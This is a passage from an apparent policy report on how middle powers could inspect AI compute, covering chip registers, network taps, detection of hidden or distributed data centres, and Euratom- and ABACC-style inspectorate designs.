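5. If all of them agree, a short verdict leaves the room. The data do not.

The sampling favours the inspectorate, because a cheat has to avoid detection every time. If an operator ran 300 prohibited workloads and the inspectorate checked one workload in a hundred, it would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The weakness is false alarms, since a mismatch might come from a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false alarm per million would produce several a day. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate them, much as ABACC has codes for the ordinary causes of a discrepancy.

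The tap comes from Oxford research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes hashing everything that enters and leaves a data centre, with a gateway device to stop anyone smuggling out information in ways the hashes would not reveal. Many of the parts already exist for other purposes. Stock exchanges, for instance, tap and time-stamp their network traffic. But nobody has shown the whole system working against a determined state, and Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft for other specialists to criticise.

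| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Chip register, sales records, site visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now, given access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now, but nobody knows how many violations they would reveal |
| Slow links between pods of chips | Existing equipment with minor changes |
| Network taps and rerunning of sampled work | Parts exist; the full system needs building and testing |
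| Power and other sensors for compute accounting | Needs research on how to interpret the readings |
| Location reports from chips | Two to four years, on a 2024 estimate |
| Chip security that rival states would trust | Years, and possibly new chips |

### Where the designers disagree

Estimates of how soon inspectors could check computing work vary considerably. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort, although developers might produce some separate devices within months. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures are design targets, so they are weak evidence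 of how long a real installation would take.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether to pursue computers that both sides can trust. Harack and colleagues want the parties to build and guard a neutral data centre together, where sensitive tests could run without either side seeing the data. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on processors that two rivals can both trust. He notes that specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He proposes instead that each side bring its own computers and compare results.

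Cankaya's approach looks safer between enemies because it requires less trust. A bloc of friendly states might be able to use something simpler, such as the security features already in their chips. But an outside rival that wanted proof of the bloc's compliance would have little reason to accept equipment that only the bloc's members had checked.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the size of training runs, though they admit it is an imperfect guide to danger. Cankaya argues that a total FLOP count, or the split between training and use, reveals too little about whether a developer is obeying more detailed rules, so he wants a record that can identify every piece of work. A new agency has good reason to prefer the simpler measure. Counting chips and limiting the connections between them would not show whether a model was safe, but inspectors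 could start before anyone perfects a network tap.

Researchers also disagree about evidence from staff. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and interviews as layers that could each verify an agreement on their own, though they are unsure how well these would work. Harack and colleagues consider such evidence too unreliable to verify an agreement alone and would use it alongside technical methods.

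### Looking for undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Some need little or none from the suspected state, some need its permission, and others depend on rules about hardware. A regional agency would have an advantage because its members could agree in advance to open records that an outsider would have to obtain by spying.

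Chip sales are the best place to start, since a hidden data centre is useless without chips. If a member's imports exceed the chips on its register, the agency knows how many chips it has to trace. The comparison does not show where those chips are, and smuggled chips may never appear in the import figures. Much of the sales data comes from foreign manufacturers, so the bloc would need their cooperation.

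Electricity records can help locate a large site. If 5,000 H100s draw 6 megawatts, a cluster of 100,000 would draw about 120 megawatts. The draft agreement notes that transmission lines for loads of this size are visible even in public satellite images, and that governments can share power data more easily than most intelligence. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants draw similar amounts, so inspectors would have to rule those out. A site with only 5,000 H100s would not stand out in electricity records.

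Commercial satellites have already proved useful for checking large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. At both, the images showed activity that did not match company announcements. Both sites were publicly known, so the study is better evidence that satellites can check construction claims than that they can find hidden buildings. It would also be hard to tell from satellite images whether a building holds AI chips or other computers, and a state could build underground or under water.

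Krawec proposes a cheaper tool, a public database modelled on the IAEA's collection of news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. The IAEA's software updates its collection twice a day, and analysts correct the labels by hand. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's consent, and Krawec rates its feasibility as high. A bloc with modest resources could therefore start with this database, although a careful violator would leave little public information for it to collect.

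Whistleblowers could reveal activity that cameras can't see, and large AI projects involve many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to an early version of Gemini. A hidden data centre would also need builders, electricians, suppliers and guards. Baker and colleagues recommend regular private meetings between inspectors and employees, so that employees don't have to find a safe way to make contact. They also recommend rewarding only reports that inspectors can confirm. A government could still limit the risk of leaks by using a small, closely watched team, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

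AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, proposes combining several of these sources in a network that would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. This is meant to counter governments' tendency to keep quiet about violators with powerful protectors. In a regional agency, it could also make it harder for neighbouring states to overlook each other's violations out of courtesy. The risk is that false alarms would have inspectors spending much of their time at other sites that use a lot of electricity, such as smelters.

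The bloc could collect all this evidence itself, but a member government determined to cheat would control much of it. It might run the electricity grid, censor the press and guard the secret site. Intercepting communications, conducting cyber operations and recruiting agents inside the programme could get around this control, but the great powers are much better at all three than the bloc. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even a facility with the power of 100,000 H100s is hard to rule out completely if its owner is actively hiding it, and that the true limit of detection depends on intelligence capabilities that outsiders cannot assess.

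Baker and colleagues accept this dependence for weaker states. They suggest that under an agreement between the United States and China, a third country could trust the two to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other violating it. That might work for such an agreement, but it offers less to a bloc whose members are checking one another, because the great powers might not care about a member's violation or might prefer to protect the violator. The bloc could probably find a very large undeclared site on its members' territory without help, but it could not be confident of finding a cluster of a few thousand chips in a closed military base.

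### Spreading a run across many sites

Those smaller clusters matter because of distributed training, in which chips in different places work on one model. Google has already trained an early Gemini model across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites and accepting a 30 per cent increase in cost. If the increase came as longer training time, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 38 days instead of 29. Each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, so none would seem important to an inspector looking for large data centres.

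For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips first and look for buildings second. Harack and colleagues go further and assume that distributed training will lose almost no efficiency, so their proposals have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Both positions seem prudent, but they make inspection much more expensive. An agency that had planned to monitor a few sites with 100,000 chips might have to monitor every site with 5,000, and then smaller ones as training methods improved.

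Splitting the work among even more sites creates other risks for the cheat. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network with tens of thousands of nodes. Technicians would have to visit each node, and any technician might report the network. The hardest arrangement to catch may therefore be a few dozen medium-sized sites, which are too small to attract attention and few enough for trusted staff to run.

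### Protecting trade secrets

At Resende, panels could hide the secret bearings while inspectors looked at the pipes. But in a data centre, the information that would best prove compliance includes the model's weights, the training code and customers' messages, which are what the owner most wants to protect.

Counting chips reveals much less than examining the computations they run. From a count, a rival might learn a site's size and layout, but not how to build its models. Members could therefore accept an inventory, cameras and limits on cabling long before they agreed to let anyone rerun their training. For closer checks, Cankaya's design uses an isolated room that, like the panels at Resende, lets inspectors get an answer without seeing everything behind it. The inspectorate's equipment could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately reported a fault, so the design needs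 a limit on faults as well as locked doors. Cankaya also suggests that the operator could require inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another. ABACC already has such a staff.

Military users will be harder to satisfy, as they were at the Iperó naval base. Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues, advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that foreign inspectors can check the chips without entering a base.

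## Whether middle powers could run an agency for AI compute

Middle powers host a small share of the world's AI chips and own an even smaller share. But they make some of the parts and machines that every advanced chip depends on, so they have more influence over AI than their share of the chips alone would give them.

### Who holds the compute

The most widely quoted shares of AI compute come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the same two figures, along with 5 per cent for the EU, but describes them as the shares of global compute that each power controls. This description overstates the evidence, because a machine's location does not determine who controls it.

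The research group Epoch AI has since estimated location and ownership separately. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate location. The group also tracked chip purchases to estimate ownership, and found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

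| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers in the 2025 dataset | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | up to 24% |

The 24 per cent includes American companies outside the top five, so companies from middle powers own less, and probably much less. The Chinese figures are uncertain too, because Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

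*How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million AI chips. Even a five per cent share would be about a million, so a European agency would have something to inspect, though most of the world's chips would be out of its reach.

### Hosting, owning and supplying

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a Cambridge study of 47 countries and territories, separates where companies have their headquarters from where production happens. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one involves work on Swiss soil. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor local production is enough to establish government control.

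Suppose Microsoft runs a data centre in Sweden with Nvidia chips. Swedish law can let inspectors into the building, and Swedish authorities can cut off its electricity. The American government can order Microsoft to stop serving a customer, or refuse a licence for replacement chips. Sweden could not make Microsoft train a model for it, but an inspectorate needs only the right to enter and a penalty for refusal, and hosting the data centre gives a government both.

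Inspectors would often have to deal with both the cloud provider that supplies the chips and the AI developer that uses them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The provider knows which chips are in the building and the developer knows what the work is for, so an agency would need authority over both to learn both.

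Middle powers have a different kind of influence as suppliers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how the American industry relies on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), optics, wafers, chemicals and memory. These suppliers could in theory withhold their goods, but Brookings advises against threatening to do so, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The United States also claims authority over some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so a supplier may not be free to choose its customers.

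An agency could also use suppliers' sales records to estimate the maximum number of AI chips made worldwide. Leading AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and South Korea is a leading producer. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks, so if memory makers reported selling 80 million stacks for B200s, that would be enough for at most 10 million chips. An agency with South Korea as a member could use Korean producers' records, but it would have to estimate sales by makers outside the bloc, such as the American company Micron.

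Trade records can reveal smuggling in a similar way. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with chips being smuggled through Malaysia. Euratom compares both ends of a uranium shipment in the same way. Epoch AI made its comparison using trade data, without help from an intelligence service. The comparison does not show where in China the servers went.

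### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could withdraw AI from its allies. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, Washington directed the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions.

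The directive to Anthropic was an export control that applied to foreign nationals. Brookings explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the controls ended.

An inspectorate would not have prevented this, because counting every chip on its territory does not give a government the power to make an American company serve its citizens. But a similar directive could halt the inspectors' own work overnight if they relied on Nvidia to confirm that a chip's identity number was genuine, or kept their records on an American cloud service. To avoid that, they would need their own servers, their own copy of the register and a way to check chips without the manufacturer's help.

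### What middle powers might do about it

The most ambitious proposal is a treaty among middle powers to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse to import their AI services. If a state crossed agreed red lines, members would jointly impose sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The hope is that staying out would become so damaging that one superpower would join, leaving the other isolated.

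The population threshold would be harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada produce more than a quarter of world GDP but have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. To reach the threshold, they would need India, or else Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. The treaty also needs a reliable way to detect when someone crosses a red line. Its designers would pair it with a verification framework such as MIRI's, but inspectors could not enter the American and Chinese data centres that mattered most until a superpower joined. The coalition might have to impose an embargo based on satellite images and leaked information, and middle powers have much weaker intelligence on China than the United States does.

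Forethought, a research group, recommends that middle powers bargain with the United States instead. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and advises middle powers to help the United States compete with China in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They could host secure data centres for AI companies, invest in those companies and support American foreign policy. To keep the bargain credible, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refused. Later, allies would get "kill switches" to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement, which seems very unlikely to appeal to any American government.

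Hosting data centres would give an agency more to inspect. But a government that had promised to help a partner might hesitate to search that partner's buildings, and a company could move its data centre to a country with looser inspections. Hosting agreements would therefore have to include inspection from the start.

Winter-Levy and his colleagues doubt that one strategy suits every future. They build four scenarios (Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World) by varying how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so Washington has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems. They find that a strong position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the ones that threaten middle powers most.

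The same two variables affect how useful an agency would be. If the gap between the best models and cheap ones is large, the most dangerous work happens at a few very large sites, mostly American, and inspectors in Europe or Japan would see little of it. If cheap models nearly match the best ones, smaller clusters matter more and middle powers host more of the compute worth checking. Inspection would be more relevant but harder, because there would be many more sites.

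Others think that nothing important can happen without the superpowers. A report from the British think tank Chatham House (2026) described coordination as close to impossible under present conditions, with the United States and China putting national advantage first, and urged governments to prepare for a crisis that might change this. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) gave a more hopeful account of middle powers, saying that they increasingly saw the need to cooperate, with British help. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argued that Britain could lead on global guardrails but needed support from Washington and Beijing.

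The columnist Gideon Rachman is more sceptical, arguing in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He is right that dependence limits what they can threaten, but it has much less effect on what they can inspect at home. Still, a government that fears losing its supply of chips may not want to carry out inspections.

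One reason for that fear, according to Brookings, is that Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that governments could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent inspectorate. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

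### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to bring the superpowers in. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
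- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only independent checking comes close to inspection, and the announcement does not mention counting chips or entering data centres. It relies on Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The institute evaluates models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. These agreements require the companies' consent, so they are a weaker basis for checking than Euratom's right of entry.

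The compact could still help a later compute agency. If G20 members accepted that outsiders may check developers' claims, negotiators could move on to deciding what those outsiders may see. But the compact would be a poor substitute for an agency, because testing a finished model cannot show whether a developer is secretly training another one.

### What past treaties suggest about the choice of inspector

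Uppsala University's database contains 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements according to Chennery and colleagues, or 33 according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The parties' own inspectors carry out 95 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms. They also carry out 53 per cent of the multilateral ones, while 26 per cent use a body that the treaty created and 21 per cent use an existing outside body.

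These figures fit the two nuclear models, but they show which arrangements governments agreed to, not whether those arrangements worked. Also, most of the bilateral arms treaties were between superpowers that would have trusted only their own inspectors.

Two other findings support having a standing body for compute, even if only two states belong to it. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors. An AI agency would depend on cameras and sensors, and someone would have to maintain them and review the data. Institutional bodies ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which check a specific suspicion, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Governments seem to prefer a neutral inspector when an inspection implies an accusation.

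Staff may cost more than equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. Fifty inspectors would cost $4 million to $6.5 million a year at international rates, and at least $25 million at industry rates. An agency could spend less by hiring ordinary technicians to count chips and check cables, and using specialists only to judge what the chips had computed.

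### An ABACC for Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea could, for example, promise to declare every site with more than 1,000 advanced AI chips and to notify each other before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither government has proposed this design. A site with 1,000 B200s would need about three and a half years to complete such a run alone.

Middle powers would soon have AI compute to declare to such an agency. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if these were no faster than the older B200, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 47 days. South Korea is funding competing groups of companies to develop national models. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese models.

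Korean inspectors would visit Japanese sites, and vice versa. Like ABACC's, the inspectors could be specialists on short assignments, which would let the agency use people it could not afford to hire permanently. But the best-qualified engineers work for companies that compete with the ones they would inspect. Samsung would not want an engineer from a Japanese electronics firm in its data centre, so the agency would have to recruit mainly from universities and public research institutes. A small joint secretariat would keep the register, run the cameras and choose the sites for unannounced visits.

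Inspectors would see chip identity numbers, cabling, building plans and power readings, but no models, code or customer data. Measurements would stay on site unless they showed a discrepancy. This would protect most trade secrets, but inspectors could not confirm what a run was for.

Industrial plans in both countries could complicate the cabling checks. Brookings recommends federated training, in which factories help improve a shared model without sending out their raw data. That would suit competing manufacturers, but it spreads one training job across many sites, the pattern inspectors find hardest to follow. The two governments would have to declare each federated project as a single run and add up the compute at all its sites.

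The agency could not impose sanctions and would report breaches to both governments. Brookings suggests that middle powers could buy and stockpile AI chips together. If Japan and South Korea did so, either could lose access to the stockpile for a breach, and neither would have to punish the other's companies directly. ABACC has no comparable penalty.

Japan and South Korea meet some of the conditions that helped Argentina and Brazil. Both have strong technical staff, similar sites and close ties to the United States. They have also quarrelled recently. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips, and did not fully restore normal trade until 2023.

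A bigger problem is that Japan and South Korea have less reason to fear each other's AI than Argentina had to fear a Brazilian bomb. A Korean inspector who missed a hidden cluster near Osaka would probably not endanger South Korea. The two governments might keep the agency going for access to shared chips or to show other countries their good conduct, but its inspectors might become complacent.

A report that found no violations would not convince China either, because China would see two American allies vouching for each other. No global inspectorate exists to repeat the measurements, so the agency could invite auditors from a country outside the alliance, such as India or Brazil, and let them choose sites at random and bring their own instruments. The agency could also test its inspections by asking each government to hide a few hundred chips, then publishing how many the other country's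 inspectors found.

### A Euratom for European data centres

The EU already has some legal powers it could build on. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in training. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, including a record of the compute used. They also let it test the model through an interface or its source code, and ask the company to restrict or withdraw it. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

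These powers concern models and the companies that supply them, and none of the three articles gives officials a right to enter a data centre and count chips. A company that trained a model in Europe but supplied it only elsewhere might have no obligations to the AI Office. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, similar to the Euratom Treaty's exclusion of defence material.

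A Euratom-style inspectorate would therefore need a new regulation that binds data-centre operators as well as developers. The regulation might, for example, cover every site in the EU with more than 1,000 advanced chips, whoever owned them. Operators would send their inventories directly to the inspectorate and report every transfer. They would also submit building plans before construction, as developers of large nuclear plants now must. Commission employees could enter at any time and get a court order if an operator refused. Large companies would be familiar with such visits, because the Commission's competition officials can inspect business premises unannounced.

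The EU could begin before it passed such a law. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres that would receive up to €10 billion of EU and national money. The Commission could make inspection a condition of the funding and test its methods at the first sites. Data centres without public money would stay outside the scheme, but the inspectorate would learn how much its checks cost and how often they raised false alarms.

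The new regulation would need clearer secrecy rules than the AI Act provides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) notes that Article 78 permits disclosure only when "strictly necessary", without defining the phrase, and that companies can claim trade-secret protection with little evidence. An operator could use such vague rules to delay an inspection for months, longer than many training runs take. The regulation could avoid this by listing what inspectors may always see, such as identity numbers, power readings and network connections. Inspectors would need stronger grounds to see code or model weights, and would examine them only inside the operator's building.

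Fines could be much heavier than anything Euratom has imposed. Under the AI Act's formula, a company with a turnover of €300 billion could owe €9 billion. Euratom formally owns plutonium, but the EU does not own the chips, so it would have a weaker claim to take them away. It could instead order an operator to disconnect part of a site until inspectors had resolved a discrepancy.

The main risk in using these powers would be political. Most of the large operators are American, and Brookings expects that the US government could respond to an independent middle-power effort by placing new conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts, or by invoking its security ties. Euratom never had to discipline a company whose government could cut off Europe's supply of nuclear technology in response. An agency that treated European and American operators the same way would be easier to defend, but the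 EU would still need enough political will to impose its first large fine.

The European courts could check whether inspectors had followed the law, and the European Parliament could question their managers, but neither would measure the chips again. Outsiders would have the same reason to doubt the inspectors' results as the Soviet Union had to doubt Euratom's, so the regulation should allow foreign auditors to make their own measurements.

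| | Japan and South Korea, on ABACC's pattern | EU, on Euratom's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Specialists from each country, on short assignments in the other | Permanent employees of the Commission |
| What they may see | Chips, cables, plans and power readings | The same, plus code and models on stronger grounds |
| How they protect secrets | Data stay on site; no inspectors from competing companies | Legal duty of secrecy; sensitive checks happen inside the site |
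| Sanctions | Reports to both governments; loss of access to a shared chip stockpile | Fines, court orders and partial disconnection |
| Who checks the inspectors | Invited auditors and published tests with hidden chips | Courts for legality; foreign auditors for measurements |

The European design is stronger in principle because it would cover foreign companies and could penalize them. The Asian design would be quicker to set up, since it needs agreement from two governments rather than 27, and better suited to testing methods. Other middle powers could join its mutual inspection scheme, but the number of inspecting pairs would rise from one with two members to 45 with ten, so a larger bloc would probably have to adopt a common inspectorate.

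### If the compute that matters is elsewhere

Both designs face the objection that a middle-power agency could not inspect sites in the United States or China, which have about 82 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022. Even if every other country joined and the agency never made a mistake, a developer could train its most dangerous model in the United States.

One reply is that much American-owned compute is in other countries. Epoch AI notes that a company based in one country may build its data centres in another, and the host country can inspect them whoever owns them. This is the best reply because it relies on powers that governments already have. Such inspections would also cover more than the famous developers, since Epoch AI found separately that the leading AI companies do not yet use most of the world's compute. A lesser-known company could rent enough chips for a large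 training run without attracting much attention.

An agency run by middle powers could keep prohibited training off its members' territory, and might catch a foreign developer using that territory to evade rules at home, but it could not limit frontier AI worldwide. A cloud company can move a training job to another country far more easily than a nuclear operator can move a reactor, so strict rules in Europe might push restricted work to the United States or the Gulf without reducing the amount of it. If a developer split one training run between Virginia and Finland, European inspectors would see only the Finnish part.

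Another reply is that a regional agency would be practice for a wider treaty. Nobody has run a full inspection system for AI chips, and many of its problems, such as how often a data centre that follows the rules produces an unexplained reading, will become clear only once one is running. If a crisis creates the opening for global coordination, as Chatham House suggests it may, governments will have little time to experiment. Argentina and Brazil were able to draft common rules within months because their specialists had already worked together for five years.

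This is a good reason to set up a small agency, but a weaker reason to set up an expensive permanent one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the agency's methods could be out of date by the time a treaty needed them. Inspectors would also learn little from friendly members about dealing with a government determined to deceive them. The practice would be much more useful if each member appointed a team to hide chips and disguise training runs, and these teams had a real chance of embarrassing the inspectors.

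One proposal is for middle powers to supply inspectors for an agreement between the United States and China. Tran argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's claims, technically capable states with ties to both can certify them, and studies South Korea, Singapore and India as candidates. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, recommends that Europe develop hardware tracking, secure computing and tamper-evident records, and offer them as a trusted third party.

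The historical record is discouraging for an agency run by middle powers, because bilateral agreements have almost always relied on the parties' own inspectors. The United States and China would probably want to use their own inspectors at data centres too. China would also have reason to doubt the neutrality of inspectors from Japan, South Korea or the EU, which have all joined an American-led supply-chain initiative.

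Middle powers might have more success offering equipment and premises than final judgements. Cankaya's verification design allows for a third party's computers beside those of the two rivals. A state could provide these computers without asking either rival to rely on its word alone, and a disagreement between the machines would give both sides a reason to investigate. India or Singapore might be acceptable to Beijing if Japan was not. But a bloc could not count on being asked to help, so it would need other reasons to pay for an agency in the meantime.
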